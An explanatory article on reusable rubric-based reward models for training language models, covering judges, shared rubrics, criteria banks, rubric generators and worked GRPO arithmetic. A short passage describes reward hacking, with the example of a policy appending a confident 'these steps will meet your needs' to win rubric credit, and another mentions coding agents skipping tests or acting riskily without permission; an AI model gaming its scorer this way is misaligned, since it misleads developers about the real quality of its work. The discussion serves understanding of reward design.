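# Using reusable rubric-based reward models to train language models

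## What a reusable rubric-based reward model is

A rubric-based reward model scores a language model's responses against a written list of criteria. Usually a second language model, the judge, decides which criteria each response meets, and a formula combines those verdicts into one number. Developers use that number as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained tries out responses and shifts toward those that score well. The reward model is reusable if some part of it (the judge, the criteria, or the means of writing criteria) serves many tasks without being rebuilt for each. Reuse is attractive largely because few projects can afford to commission a large set of expert-written criteria more than once. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for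 the 5,000 medical conversations in the HealthBench benchmark.

### Policies, reward models and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat starts by switching at random and, over many trials, learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the entire response, so the policy is the language model being trained. An episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the whole response receives a single score.

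Nobody can write a formula for a good summary the way they can for the thermostat's reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead uses a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which responses people prefer. Lambert outlines three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

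An early version for language models came from OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best one. They had found that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, and that comparisons carried almost as much information. If *r(x, y)* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*, the predicted chance that a labeler picks option *b* is

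$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

and fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the options that people really picked get high probability. About 5,000 such choices were enough to teach a model to continue stories in a cheerful or a descriptive style. Summarization took 60,000.

With a reward model in hand, the training objective for the policy π is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

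The first term is the expected reward over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in this case how much the policy differs from the reference model π_ref, which is normally the model at the start of this training stage. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

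For a single response, the penalty is β times log(π/π_ref). If the policy is now twice as likely to give a response as it was originally, the penalty is about 0.69β. If the response has become less likely, the penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty is never negative. Programs usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the response and spread the KL penalty over its tokens, the word fragments from which the model builds text, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

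Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores mean little on other text. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Lambert also derives the policy that would maximize the objective exactly:

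$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training approximates this at best, but the formula gives a feel for β. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 1 the optimal policy prefers the higher-scoring response by a factor of about 1.1, and at β = 0.1 by about 2.7. It makes no difference to the arithmetic whether the response deserved the extra 0.1.

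### From preferences to written criteria

In the objective, *r* doesn't have to come from human comparisons, and there are reasons to want another source. A reward model trained on such comparisons holds its standards in its parameters, where nobody can read them. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that scores 0.6543 on a scale from 0 to 1. That number might measure helpfulness, correctness, coherence or some blend of them. Such models also need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial patterns in the data, such as a preference for longer answers.

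Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a list of written principles. In Lambert's account, a model first revised its own answers in light of the principles, and the revised answers became training data. A language model then chose the better of two answers using a principle from the list, and those choices replaced human preferences in otherwise ordinary RLHF. The same list applied to every prompt, but the principles reached the policy only indirectly, through pairwise choices, and the reward contained no separate judgment on any principle. Later work scored responses on the criteria themselves. Chen and colleagues class OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) with the rubrics that reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition.

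Meanwhile, another training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, had dropped learned reward models for tasks that software can check. In mathematics and programming, software can compare a final answer with the known one or run a set of tests, and the result serves as the reward. The method works well on such tasks but doesn't extend to questions whose answers can't be checked this way. A question about how to manage a chronic illness, for example, may have many acceptable answers, which differ in accuracy, completeness and tone.

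In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the method to such questions. They had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, guided by a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini judging its responses. They point out that an answer key is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion that a program can check. With more criteria, a response that gets some things right earns part of the reward, whereas an all-or-nothing check would give it zero.

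Gunjal and colleagues' best variant beat a policy trained on the judge's bare rating from 1 to 10 by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because, although physicians wrote the criteria, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. The GPQA-Diamond gain is harder to dismiss because each answer is either right or wrong. Gunjal and colleagues published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, by which time rubrics had become a common source of reward for open-ended tasks.

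Rubric-based reward models were also attractive because their scores are easier to understand and correct. A developer who distrusts a score can look up which criterion the response failed and rewrite that criterion if it measures the wrong thing. A preference-trained model has no written criteria to inspect, so correcting it requires collecting more comparisons and training it again.

### Rubric, judge and aggregation rule

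The word rubric comes from education, where teachers use lists of criteria to mark essays consistently. Chen and colleagues say the criteria in a rubric for language models should be explicit, organized, separable from one another, and open to independent checking.

Among their experiments Gunjal and colleagues included a rubric that stayed the same for every prompt. Its four criteria, in paraphrase, run as follows:

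1. The response is correct and contains nothing that could mislead the user.
2. It answers every essential part of the question in enough detail.
3. It is concise.
4. It meets the user's practical needs with advice the user can act on.

This is a shared rubric. Suppose a user writes: "I take lisinopril for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache, and if not, what else could I use?" The policy replies in two accurate sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, strain the kidneys, so the user should not take it without medical advice. The reply doesn't suggest an alternative.

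The judge takes the question, the response and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. Here the response meets the first and third criteria but fails the second because it answers only half the question. The fourth is debatable. A lenient judge might pass it because the user can act on "avoid ibuprofen", while a strict judge would fail it because that advice doesn't relieve the user's headache.

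An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts into a number. The simplest one, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, counts each pass as 1 and each failure as 0 and takes the average. The lenient judge's verdicts average 0.75 and the strict judge's average 0.5. Other rules give the criteria unequal weights, so that a factual error lowers the score more than a clumsy sentence does.

So one response has two scores under a single rubric, and a different aggregation rule would give it others. This is why the term "rubric-based reward model", or "the scorer" for short, covers the judge, the rubric and the aggregation rule. The scorer's output is the training reward, which replaces *r(x, y)* in the objective above. The example also shows how hard it is to keep criteria separate, since under the strict judge the response fails two of the four criteria because of a single omission, the missing alternative.

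A prompt-specific rubric, by contrast, lists criteria for a single question. One of the medical questions in the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two with the highest weight, 5 each, require the correct formula for the total deficit and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents over those four hours. Another, with a lower weight, requires the reason for correcting only part of the deficit at first. A judge with little medical knowledge could check for the figure of 150. Under the shared rubric, the judge has to decide whether the response is correct without being given the answer, so it needs the medical knowledge itself.

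### What can be reused, and what "fixed" means

The bicarbonate rubric can't be used for the ibuprofen question, but the same judge and formula could score both responses. So when someone calls a scorer reusable, it matters whether they mean the rubric, the judge or the formula.

The reusable part may be the judge. R3, for example, takes any written rubric as part of its input, so a user can change the criteria without retraining the model. The same judge could then score a policy that answers medical questions and one that writes essays, even if their rubrics share no criteria.

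The reusable part may be the rubric. The four shared criteria don't mention any drug or disease, and they would fit questions about tax with almost no change. But this generality made the rubric less effective in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, where training with it produced a weaker policy than training with prompt-specific rubrics.

The reusable part may instead be the source of the rubrics, either a bank from which a developer draws criteria for a new task or a generator that writes them. Chen and colleagues cite Rubicon (2025) as a large repository of reusable rubric-based rewards. A generator is typically a language model with standing instructions, which it uses to write new criteria for each question. Gunjal and colleagues instruct theirs to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, each with a category and a weight. Lambert describes a common mixed approach, in which a supervising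 language model starts from a general rubric for the whole domain and works out the detail for each prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues call prompt-specific rubrics reusable in a narrower sense. During training, the policy answers each prompt many times (16 in their experiments), and one rubric scores all the answers. This saves labor within a task but not on the next task, which needs its own rubric.

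Whether a scorer is fixed is separate from whether it is reusable. A fixed scorer does not change while the policy trains, whatever happens to it before or after. The bicarbonate rubric is fixed if its author finishes it before training begins, though it serves only one question. A reusable scorer may change during a run. Ziegler and colleagues used new human choices to refit their preference-trained reward model 19 times during training, because the policy was drifting toward text unlike anything the reward model had seen. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained against a fixed reward model 71% of the time. For the style tasks, refitting made no difference.

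Rubrics allow the same thing in a more readable form. OnlineRubrics (2025), as Chen and colleagues describe it, compares the current policy's responses with those of a reference policy at each training step and derives new criteria from the differences. The criteria change while the judge can stay the same, so calling a reward model "fixed" requires specifying which part is fixed.

The scorer is a proxy for quality, whether or not it is fixed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which is not the same as meeting the rubric's aim. Over-optimization is continuing to train after increases in the training reward stop improving responses. Reward hacking is raising the training reward by exploiting the scorer's errors or omissions instead of improving the response.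 For example, a policy could earn credit for the fourth health criterion by ending every answer with a confident "these steps will meet your needs".

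## Choosing what to reuse across tasks

A developer who wants one scorer for medical advice, essays and code has to decide which part of it to reuse. If only the judge is reused, the criteria can change with each prompt, but someone has to write them. Reusing the criteria avoids that work, but it produced weaker policies in the two training comparisons described below. Developers can use banks of criteria and criteria generators to try to get specific criteria without paying an expert for every prompt, though how well these transfer depends a good deal on the test.

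### A judge that accepts any rubric

Anugraha and colleagues define their judge, R3, as a function

$$f(t, i, a, r) = (e, s)$$

where *t* is the instruction for the task, *i* the input, *a* one or two responses and *r* the rubric. The output is an explanation *e* and a score *s*. For the ibuprofen question, *t* might ask for a rating of medical advice, *i* would be the user's question, *a* the two-sentence reply and *r* the four shared criteria.

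R3 can give a single response a whole-number score from 1 to 5 (pointwise), pick the better of two responses (pairwise), or answer true or false (binary). The binary format is closest to the pass-or-fail verdicts in the ibuprofen example, where a developer would call the judge once per criterion.

ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, also scores separate qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but its developers fixed that list when they trained it. Adding "suggests an alternative drug" would require retraining the model. With R3, a developer can add the criterion by typing it into the input.

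To teach a model to follow whatever rubric it receives, Anugraha and colleagues needed examples that pair many different rubrics with correct scores. They built them in five steps:

1. They started from more than 4 million public examples, grouped similar ones together and chose a varied 20,000, with a quota for each source dataset.
2. They added a rubric wherever an example had none. For pairwise and binary tasks they used templates with three alternative phrasings, and for pointwise tasks the OpenAI model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the criteria.
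3. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scored each example and explained its score.
4. They discarded every example on which DeepSeek-R1's score differed from the known label, which left about 14,000.
5. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempt each remaining example five times without reasoning first, and dropped those it got right every time. About 4,000 were left.

The fourth step keeps faulty explanations out of the training data. It also removes the cases that a strong judge got wrong, some of which are probably the hardest to judge.

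Anugraha and colleagues then fine-tuned several open models on the 14,000 or the 4,000 examples, far fewer than the roughly 974,000 in ArmoRM's training set. They tested the results on RM-Bench and RewardBench, two collections of response pairs in which the better response is known. Small and older models gained the most from the 14,000 examples. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 58.9% to 75.2% on RM-Bench and from 74.1% to 85.2% on RewardBench. Qwen3-14B, which already scored well, rose from 81.5% to 84.0% on RM-Bench and from 88.7% to 89.6% on RewardBench. It matched the best version of RM-R1, a reasoning reward model more than twice its size, on RM-Bench and scored slightly lower on RewardBench.

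A reward model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at judging open-ended work. Most of Qwen3-14B's improvement on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code, where software can often check answers without a reward model. Its score on the chat portion fell from 76.4% to 73.4%, although the smaller Qwen3 models improved there. All three Qwen3 sizes also became worse at judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, with the smallest dropping from 75.9% to 66.7%.

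Rubrics clearly help R3, which scored 83.5% on RM-Bench against 76.3% for a version trained without them. Every test example came with its own rubric, so all of R3's results are for rubrics absent from its training data. Without results on familiar rubrics to compare with, we can't tell how much accuracy R3 loses on new ones. Because of the templates, a new pairwise rubric may also have looked much like an old one, which makes the loss even harder to judge. The results for Prometheus 2, an older rubric-based judge, suggest that the loss can be large. It had the best result of any model on FeedbackBench, a benchmark of rubric-based ratings, but scored 55.0% on RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. Anugraha and colleagues suspect that it had adapted to FeedbackBench's kind of rubric.

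Reusable reward models can also do poorly on pairs of responses that are difficult to tell apart. RubricBench contains 1,147 such pairs, each with a prompt, a human preference and a set of human-written criteria. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to test Rubric-ARM, a newer system from 2026 in which one model proposes rubrics and another judges with them. Rubric-ARM chose the preferred response 48.6% of the time. When Sun and colleagues kept its rubrics but substituted a much larger judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose only to 52.0%. The same large judge reached 55.2% with no rubric and 83.1% with the human-written criteria, so it could judge well but needed better criteria than Rubric-ARM gave it. A good score on an ordinary benchmark is little evidence that a model will do well on these pairs. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on Qwen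 scored 85.2% on RewardBench in Anugraha and colleagues' tests, but 46.0% on RubricBench in Sun and colleagues' tests.

### One rubric for every prompt

Gunjal and colleagues say their four shared criteria did poorly because such criteria leave out the requirements of the particular prompt and the mistakes people commonly make on it. But the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the prompt-specific rubrics were written using a reference answer and gave the judge part of that answer, which the shared rubric didn't.

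Another of their experiments helps to separate the effect of specific criteria from that of a reference answer. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. A policy rewarded with the judge's rating alone, without a rubric, scored 23.9%. Prompt-specific rubrics raised the score to 32.0% when written without a reference answer and 35.9% when written with one. Specific criteria therefore helped even without a reference answer, and adding one helped further. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, about the same as the best synthetic ones. The experiment didn't include the shared rubric, so its disadvantage against specific rubrics written without a reference answer is still unmeasured.

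*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, from peer review. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read a scientific paper, diagnose a given type of weakness and suggest a revision. They first fine-tuned it on examples derived from real reviews and author replies, then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For GRPO, they tried three rewards, which were a direct rating by GPT-5.4, a score from a single rubric for all examples of a task, and a score from a separate rubric for each example. GPT-5.4 wrote the per-example rubrics after seeing two reference answers and several of the fine-tuned model's own attempts, so that the criteria could address the model's actual mistakes.

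| Training | Diagnosis: technical accuracy | Diagnosis: overall | Suggestion: actionability | Suggestion: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Then GRPO with one rubric per task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Then GRPO with a direct rating | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Then GRPO with a rubric per example | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The task-level rubric did 4.4 to 8.3 points worse than no rubric, even though it only had to cover one kind of work. On three of the four measures, the policy finished slightly below its starting score. A criterion such as "the suggestion is specific" applies to every review, but it doesn't identify which experiment is missing from a particular paper.

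The exact numbers warrant some caution. GPT-5.4 wrote the specific rubrics, supplied the semantic part of the rewards and graded the final results, so a policy trained on its criteria may have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly. The direct rating also resembles the final grading more closely than a fixed checklist does. Ma and colleagues had people compare the finished model with other systems on 200 examples, and their judgments largely agreed with GPT-5.4's, but those comparisons didn't cover the alternative rewards.

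A shared rubric can be more concrete if its developers study the work first. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes one for coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software for a user. Its developers sampled real conversations and recorded agent runs, then asked two strong models what distinguished the successful ones. Experts merged, split and redefined the proposed features until they had a stable list of 24. Thirteen of these concern the agent's conduct, such as skipping tests or taking risky actions without permission. Developing the list takes substantial effort, but it is done once and covers every later coding task. Some features still don't apply to every task. Those about the user's follow-up are meaningful only if the user writes again after the agent finishes, so in other cases a scorer has to omit them or make up a verdict.

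Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a shared rubric for a different purpose, to help train Kimi K2 on tasks such as writing a research report, which Kimi's announcement describes as usually non-verifiable. It also trained the model on tasks that software can check. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the company first used open-source and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge responses. One instance of K2 then compared pairs of responses from another. A core rubric described the main behaviors Moonshot wanted. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the company's technical report, also lists prescriptive and human-annotated rubrics. A tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean gives the core values as clarity, conversational fluency and objective interaction, and mentions prescriptive rules against opening with praise and against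 justification.

These criteria concern the manner of a response, and they make as much sense for a poem as for tax advice. Unlike the four criteria of Gunjal and colleagues, they don't assess whether the content is correct. Moonshot's choice suggests that it's reasonable to share criteria for tone across tasks and use other criteria for substance. But it isn't evidence that a core rubric would be enough alone. Moonshot trained K2 on several rubrics and verifiable tasks together, so the quality of K2's writing can't be credited to any one of them.

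### Drawing criteria from a bank

A bank of many criteria is a compromise between using one rubric for everything and writing a new one for every prompt. A selection rule picks a few criteria from the bank for each prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that the bank's criteria should distinguish between responses of similar quality, and that models asked to write a rubric tend to describe good answers in general. Clarity and completeness, for example, are desirable but may not distinguish two decent responses, because both may have them.

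Their method starts from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. For about 36,600 such pairs, GPT-OSS-120B proposed criteria that told the two responses apart, and the program merged duplicates into one bank. The judge then compares responses *a* and *b* on a criterion and returns a number *z* between −1.25 and 1.25. If only *a* passes, *z* starts at 1, if only *b* passes it starts at −1, and otherwise it starts at 0. The judge's preference on that criterion then adds or subtracts 0.25. The total for a pair is

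$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, a, b)$$

where *w_i* is the importance of criterion *i* everywhere and *α_i(x)* is its relevance to prompt *x*. A small neural network calculates the relevance from the words of the prompt and sets most of the values to exactly zero. A positive *F* means that *a* wins.

Suppose two criteria are relevant to a prompt. The first has relevance 0.6 and importance 2, and the second has relevance 0.4 and importance 1. Only response *a* passes the first criterion, and the judge also prefers *a* on it, so *z* is 1.25. Both responses pass the second, but the judge prefers *b* on it, so *z* is −0.25. The total is 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 1.4, so *a* wins.

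Sun and colleagues fitted the relevance network and the importance weights to make *F* positive for the preferred responses. They then looked for pairs that the scorer still ranked wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. For each of these pairs, a language model wrote a new response that was plausible but worse than the preferred one, and new criteria came from these hard cases. After three rounds, the bank held roughly a thousand criteria, 86 of them active. The scorer uses the top six for each prompt.

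With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the bank reached 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as the human-written rubrics. Sun and colleagues also froze the bank and changed the judge, and these results matter more for reuse. Across five judges from three developers, accuracy averaged 80.6% with the bank, compared with 57.4% for the same judges without rubrics and 57.3% when each judge wrote its own. The lowest result with the bank was 77.4%, from GPT-OSS-20B.

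When Sun and colleagues weighted the six selected criteria equally, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. A developer who copied the criteria into a new project without their fitted weights would therefore lose most of the benefit. Scoring each response on its own, as most reinforcement learning requires, lowered accuracy only to 79.7%.

The bank was less useful elsewhere. Its average score on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-OSS-120B without a rubric. It lowered the judge's score on the safety portions of RewardBench (from 91.4% to 82.8%) and RewardBench 2 (from 83.3% to 72.4%). The bank also has gaps in its criteria. In one RubricBench case, a user asks for a polished version of a self-introduction for graduate school. One response rewrites the text, and the other gives four bullet points of advice. The bank ranked the advice higher for its clear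 structure because no criterion covered whether the response had done what the user asked. All of these results come from fixed pairs of responses. Sun and colleagues did not train a policy on the bank's scores, and they note that the bank inherits any bias of the judge that helped build it.

*From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) uses old rubrics written by people to help a model write new ones, including for different subjects. In the paper's example, a user wants a hotel for two nights for at most $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The most similar old case is a hotel request with a limit of $300 per night, so its rubric would check the wrong figure. A restaurant rubric that requires the bill to include the service charge would be more useful. The paper's system, RubricDuo, therefore links each old criterion to a general concept such as "budget compliance". For a new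 prompt, it drafts a rubric from the relevant concepts and the most similar old cases, then revises each criterion using old criteria that share its concept.

On HealthBench, Deng and colleagues measured how often a good response scored strictly higher than a worse one, so that ties counted as failures. The results depended on where the old rubrics came from:

| Source of the rubric | Good response scored higher |
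|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.0% |
| RubricDuo with old HealthBench rubrics | 52.0% |
| Written by physicians | 56.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone, transfer experiment | 41.4% |
| RubricDuo with old RubricBench rubrics | 47.9% |

RubricDuo gained 12 points with old rubrics from the same field. With RubricBench's rubrics, which cover general chat, code and science instead, it gained 6.5, a little more than half as much. RubricDuo's transferred rubrics were only slightly closer to the physicians' criteria than rubrics written from the prompt alone, scoring 20.4 versus 19.0 on a 0-to-100 measure of overlap. Some simpler ways of reusing old rubrics did no better than ignoring them. For example, retrieving similar individual criteria gave 40.9% in the transfer experiment.

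These numbers are not directly comparable with the 80.6% for the bank of Sun and colleagues, because the experiments differ in almost everything. Even on RubricBench, Deng and colleagues used a different judge and only 230 test prompts, and their human-written rubrics reached 75.1%, not 83.1%. RubricDuo scored 53.3% there, compared with 47.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone. The two papers' results are compatible if a bank of criteria carries over to new judges more easily than to new subjects, but neither team tested both changes with one method.

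Deng and colleagues also report two results that make elaborate rubric banks look less necessary. Replacing the concept links with an ordinary search that combined meaning and keywords lowered RubricDuo's accuracy on RubricBench by only 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. Old rubrics also helped much less when a better model generated the new ones. RubricDuo beat rubrics written from the prompt alone by 9.5 points with Qwen3.5-flash as the generator, but by only 1 point with the newer Qwen3.8-flash.

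### Having a model write new criteria

A rubric generator reuses only its instructions from one task to the next. *QUBRIC* (2026) instructs a model to compare a stronger response, from a teacher model, with a weaker one from the policy. The model turns each explicit constraint in the prompt into a critical criterion, along with anything good that only the stronger response contains. It must also include in each criterion every fact that the judge needs. The same instructions thus produce a dosage check for one prompt and a word limit for another. Content that appears in both responses also becomes critical, on the assumption that it is probably essential, so a mistake that the teacher and the policy share could become a requirement.

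The choice of model to write the rubrics had a modest effect in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. Without reference answers, a policy trained with rubrics from GPT-4o scored 34.2% on their HealthBench test, and one trained with rubrics from the small Qwen-7B-Instruct scored 31.9%. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised the trained policy's score from 32.4% to 35.9%. Where reference answers exist, supplying them seems more worthwhile than using a larger model to write the rubrics.

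Sun and colleagues' results look much less favorable to rubric generators. On RubricBench, GPT-5.4 chose the right response 61.1% of the time without a rubric and 60.3% with one it had written. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, because RubricBench's pairs are unusually hard to separate, while 16 responses from a small policy in training may differ in ways that ordinary criteria capture. GPT-5.4 also used its own criteria, whereas Gunjal and colleagues had stronger models write criteria for GPT-4o-mini, so the criteria could add information that GPT-4o-mini lacked.

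A generator doesn't produce the same rubric twice. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents, compared rubrics for 200 training examples with versions that people had revised. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, and scores under them differed from scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics by 0.115 on the study's weighted error measure. Scores differed by 0.120 on the same measure across five separate generations by GPT-5.1, so running the generator again changed the scores about as much as human revision did. The researchers considered this stable enough for training, but the variation would be enough to obscure a difference between two policies if each were scored under a newly generated set of rubrics.

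### Comparable scores and the spread of errors

Scores from different prompts are easiest to compare under a shared rubric, since 0.75 always means that a response met three of the four criteria. With prompt-specific rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues divide the weight of the criteria that a response meets by the total weight. This puts every score on the same scale, but some rubrics can still be more demanding than others. In the bicarbonate rubric, the six positive criteria have a total weight of 22. A short answer that recommends 150 milliequivalents and explains why the first correction should be partial gets 5 + 4 = 9 points out of 22, or 0.41. The same answer might satisfy a doctor, and it could score 1 under the four shared criteria. An average over many such prompts can therefore rise or fall because the mix of prompts has changed. GRPO is less sensitive to this because it compares responses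 to the same prompt, but the average can still mislead a developer who uses it to measure progress.

Reuse also determines how many prompts an error reaches. If an expert writes 510 instead of 150 in the bicarbonate rubric, the error affects only that question. A fault in a generator's instructions can affect many more, and the material published by Gunjal and colleagues contains a likely example. Their instructions for medical rubrics ask for "pitfall" criteria that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and have a negative weight, so a response loses credit when it fits the description. For the variant that adds up separate verdicts, however, they gave pitfalls a positive weight of 0.9, assuming the wording was positive, as in "avoids misinformation". The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection. Unless someone reworded it before training,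 a judge that applied it literally would give a response credit for leaving out the risks.

The medical dataset has more than 20,000 pitfall criteria. In a separate test on HealthBench, removing the pitfalls left the trained policy's score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are bad at anticipating mistakes. They may well be right, but inconsistent wording could also explain the result.

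The table compares the options on these points. A judge always needs a rubric from one of the other rows, so a real scorer combines at least two options.

| What the developer reuses | Authoring cost | Specificity | Comparability of scores across tasks | How far one error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that accepts any rubric | Thousands of labeled examples to train one, or nothing for an existing model; rubrics cost extra | As specific as the rubric it receives | The judge's habits stay constant, but rubrics differ in difficulty | A misreading can affect every task with a similar criterion |
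| Shared rubric | A few general sentences, or a longer expert study for one domain | Low; misses what a particular prompt requires | Highest, although some prompts remain harder than others | An omission or a bad criterion affects every prompt |
| Bank of criteria | Tens of thousands of preference pairs, or about a thousand human-written rubrics | Medium to high within the subjects it covers | Partial; prompts share some criteria and weights | A bad criterion affects the prompts that select it, and a gap affects all prompts that need it |
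| Generator of prompt-specific rubrics | One set of instructions and a model call per prompt; reference answers improve the result | High, especially with a reference answer | Low; each rubric has its own difficulty, and a second generation changes the scores | A slip affects one prompt, and a fault in the instructions can affect all of them |

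## Turning rubric verdicts into policy updates

Training a policy on a rubric repeats a loop of five steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The judge decides which criteria each response meets.
3. The aggregation rule turns the verdicts on each response into a reward.
4. The training algorithm converts the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the response did than expected.
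5. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and doing so shows how much damage one wrong verdict can cause.

### The reward formula

Let *v_j* be 1 if the judge finds that a response meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and let *w_j* be the criterion's weight. The usual reward is a normalized weighted sum:

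$$R = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights. The denominator adds up only the positive weights, so a response that meets every desirable criterion and makes none of the listed mistakes scores 1. The clip function raises negative scores to 0. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) modeled this rule on HealthBench's scoring. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) includes it in an open-source library for rubric-based grading and adds a variant for rubrics that list only mistakes, in which the score starts at 1 and falls with each mistake.

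Suppose a rubric has four desirable criteria with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a fifth with weight −5 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that meets the first two criteria but recommends the dose gets (4 + 3 − 5)/10 = 0.2. A response that meets only the weight-3 criterion and recommends the dose gets (3 − 5)/10 = −0.2. Clipping raises this to 0, which is also the score of an empty response, and further mistakes can't lower it.

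### Group relative policy optimization, worked through

A reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to forecast the reward and subtracts the forecast. GRPO does without the second network and subtracts the group's average instead:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

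where *G* is the number of responses in the group. Take the four desirable criteria alone, and suppose that the policy writes four responses. Their average reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the judge then falsely credits response D with the weight-4 criterion.

| Response | Weights of criteria met | Reward | Advantage | Reward with false credit | Advantage with false credit |
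|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3 | 0.7 | +1.00 | 0.7 | +1.00 |
| B | 4, 2 | 0.6 | +0.33 | 0.6 | −1.00 |
| C | 3, 2, 1 | 0.6 | +0.33 | 0.6 | −1.00 |
| D | 3 | 0.3 | −1.67 | 0.7 | +1.00 |

D now ties with A. The average rises to 0.65 and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, so the advantages of B and C go from slightly positive to clearly negative, even though the judge assessed both correctly. One false verdict out of sixteen reversed the direction of three of the four updates. Under PPO, the same error would raise D's advantage without directly lowering those of B and C, because PPO doesn't compute its baseline from the other responses.

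Larger groups reduce the effect of an isolated error. With 32 responses in the same proportions, one false credit would lower the advantages of B and C only from 0.33 to about 0.26. A larger group doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake on every response like D.

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so it also reinforces the passage that misled the judge. For each token it maximizes

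$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

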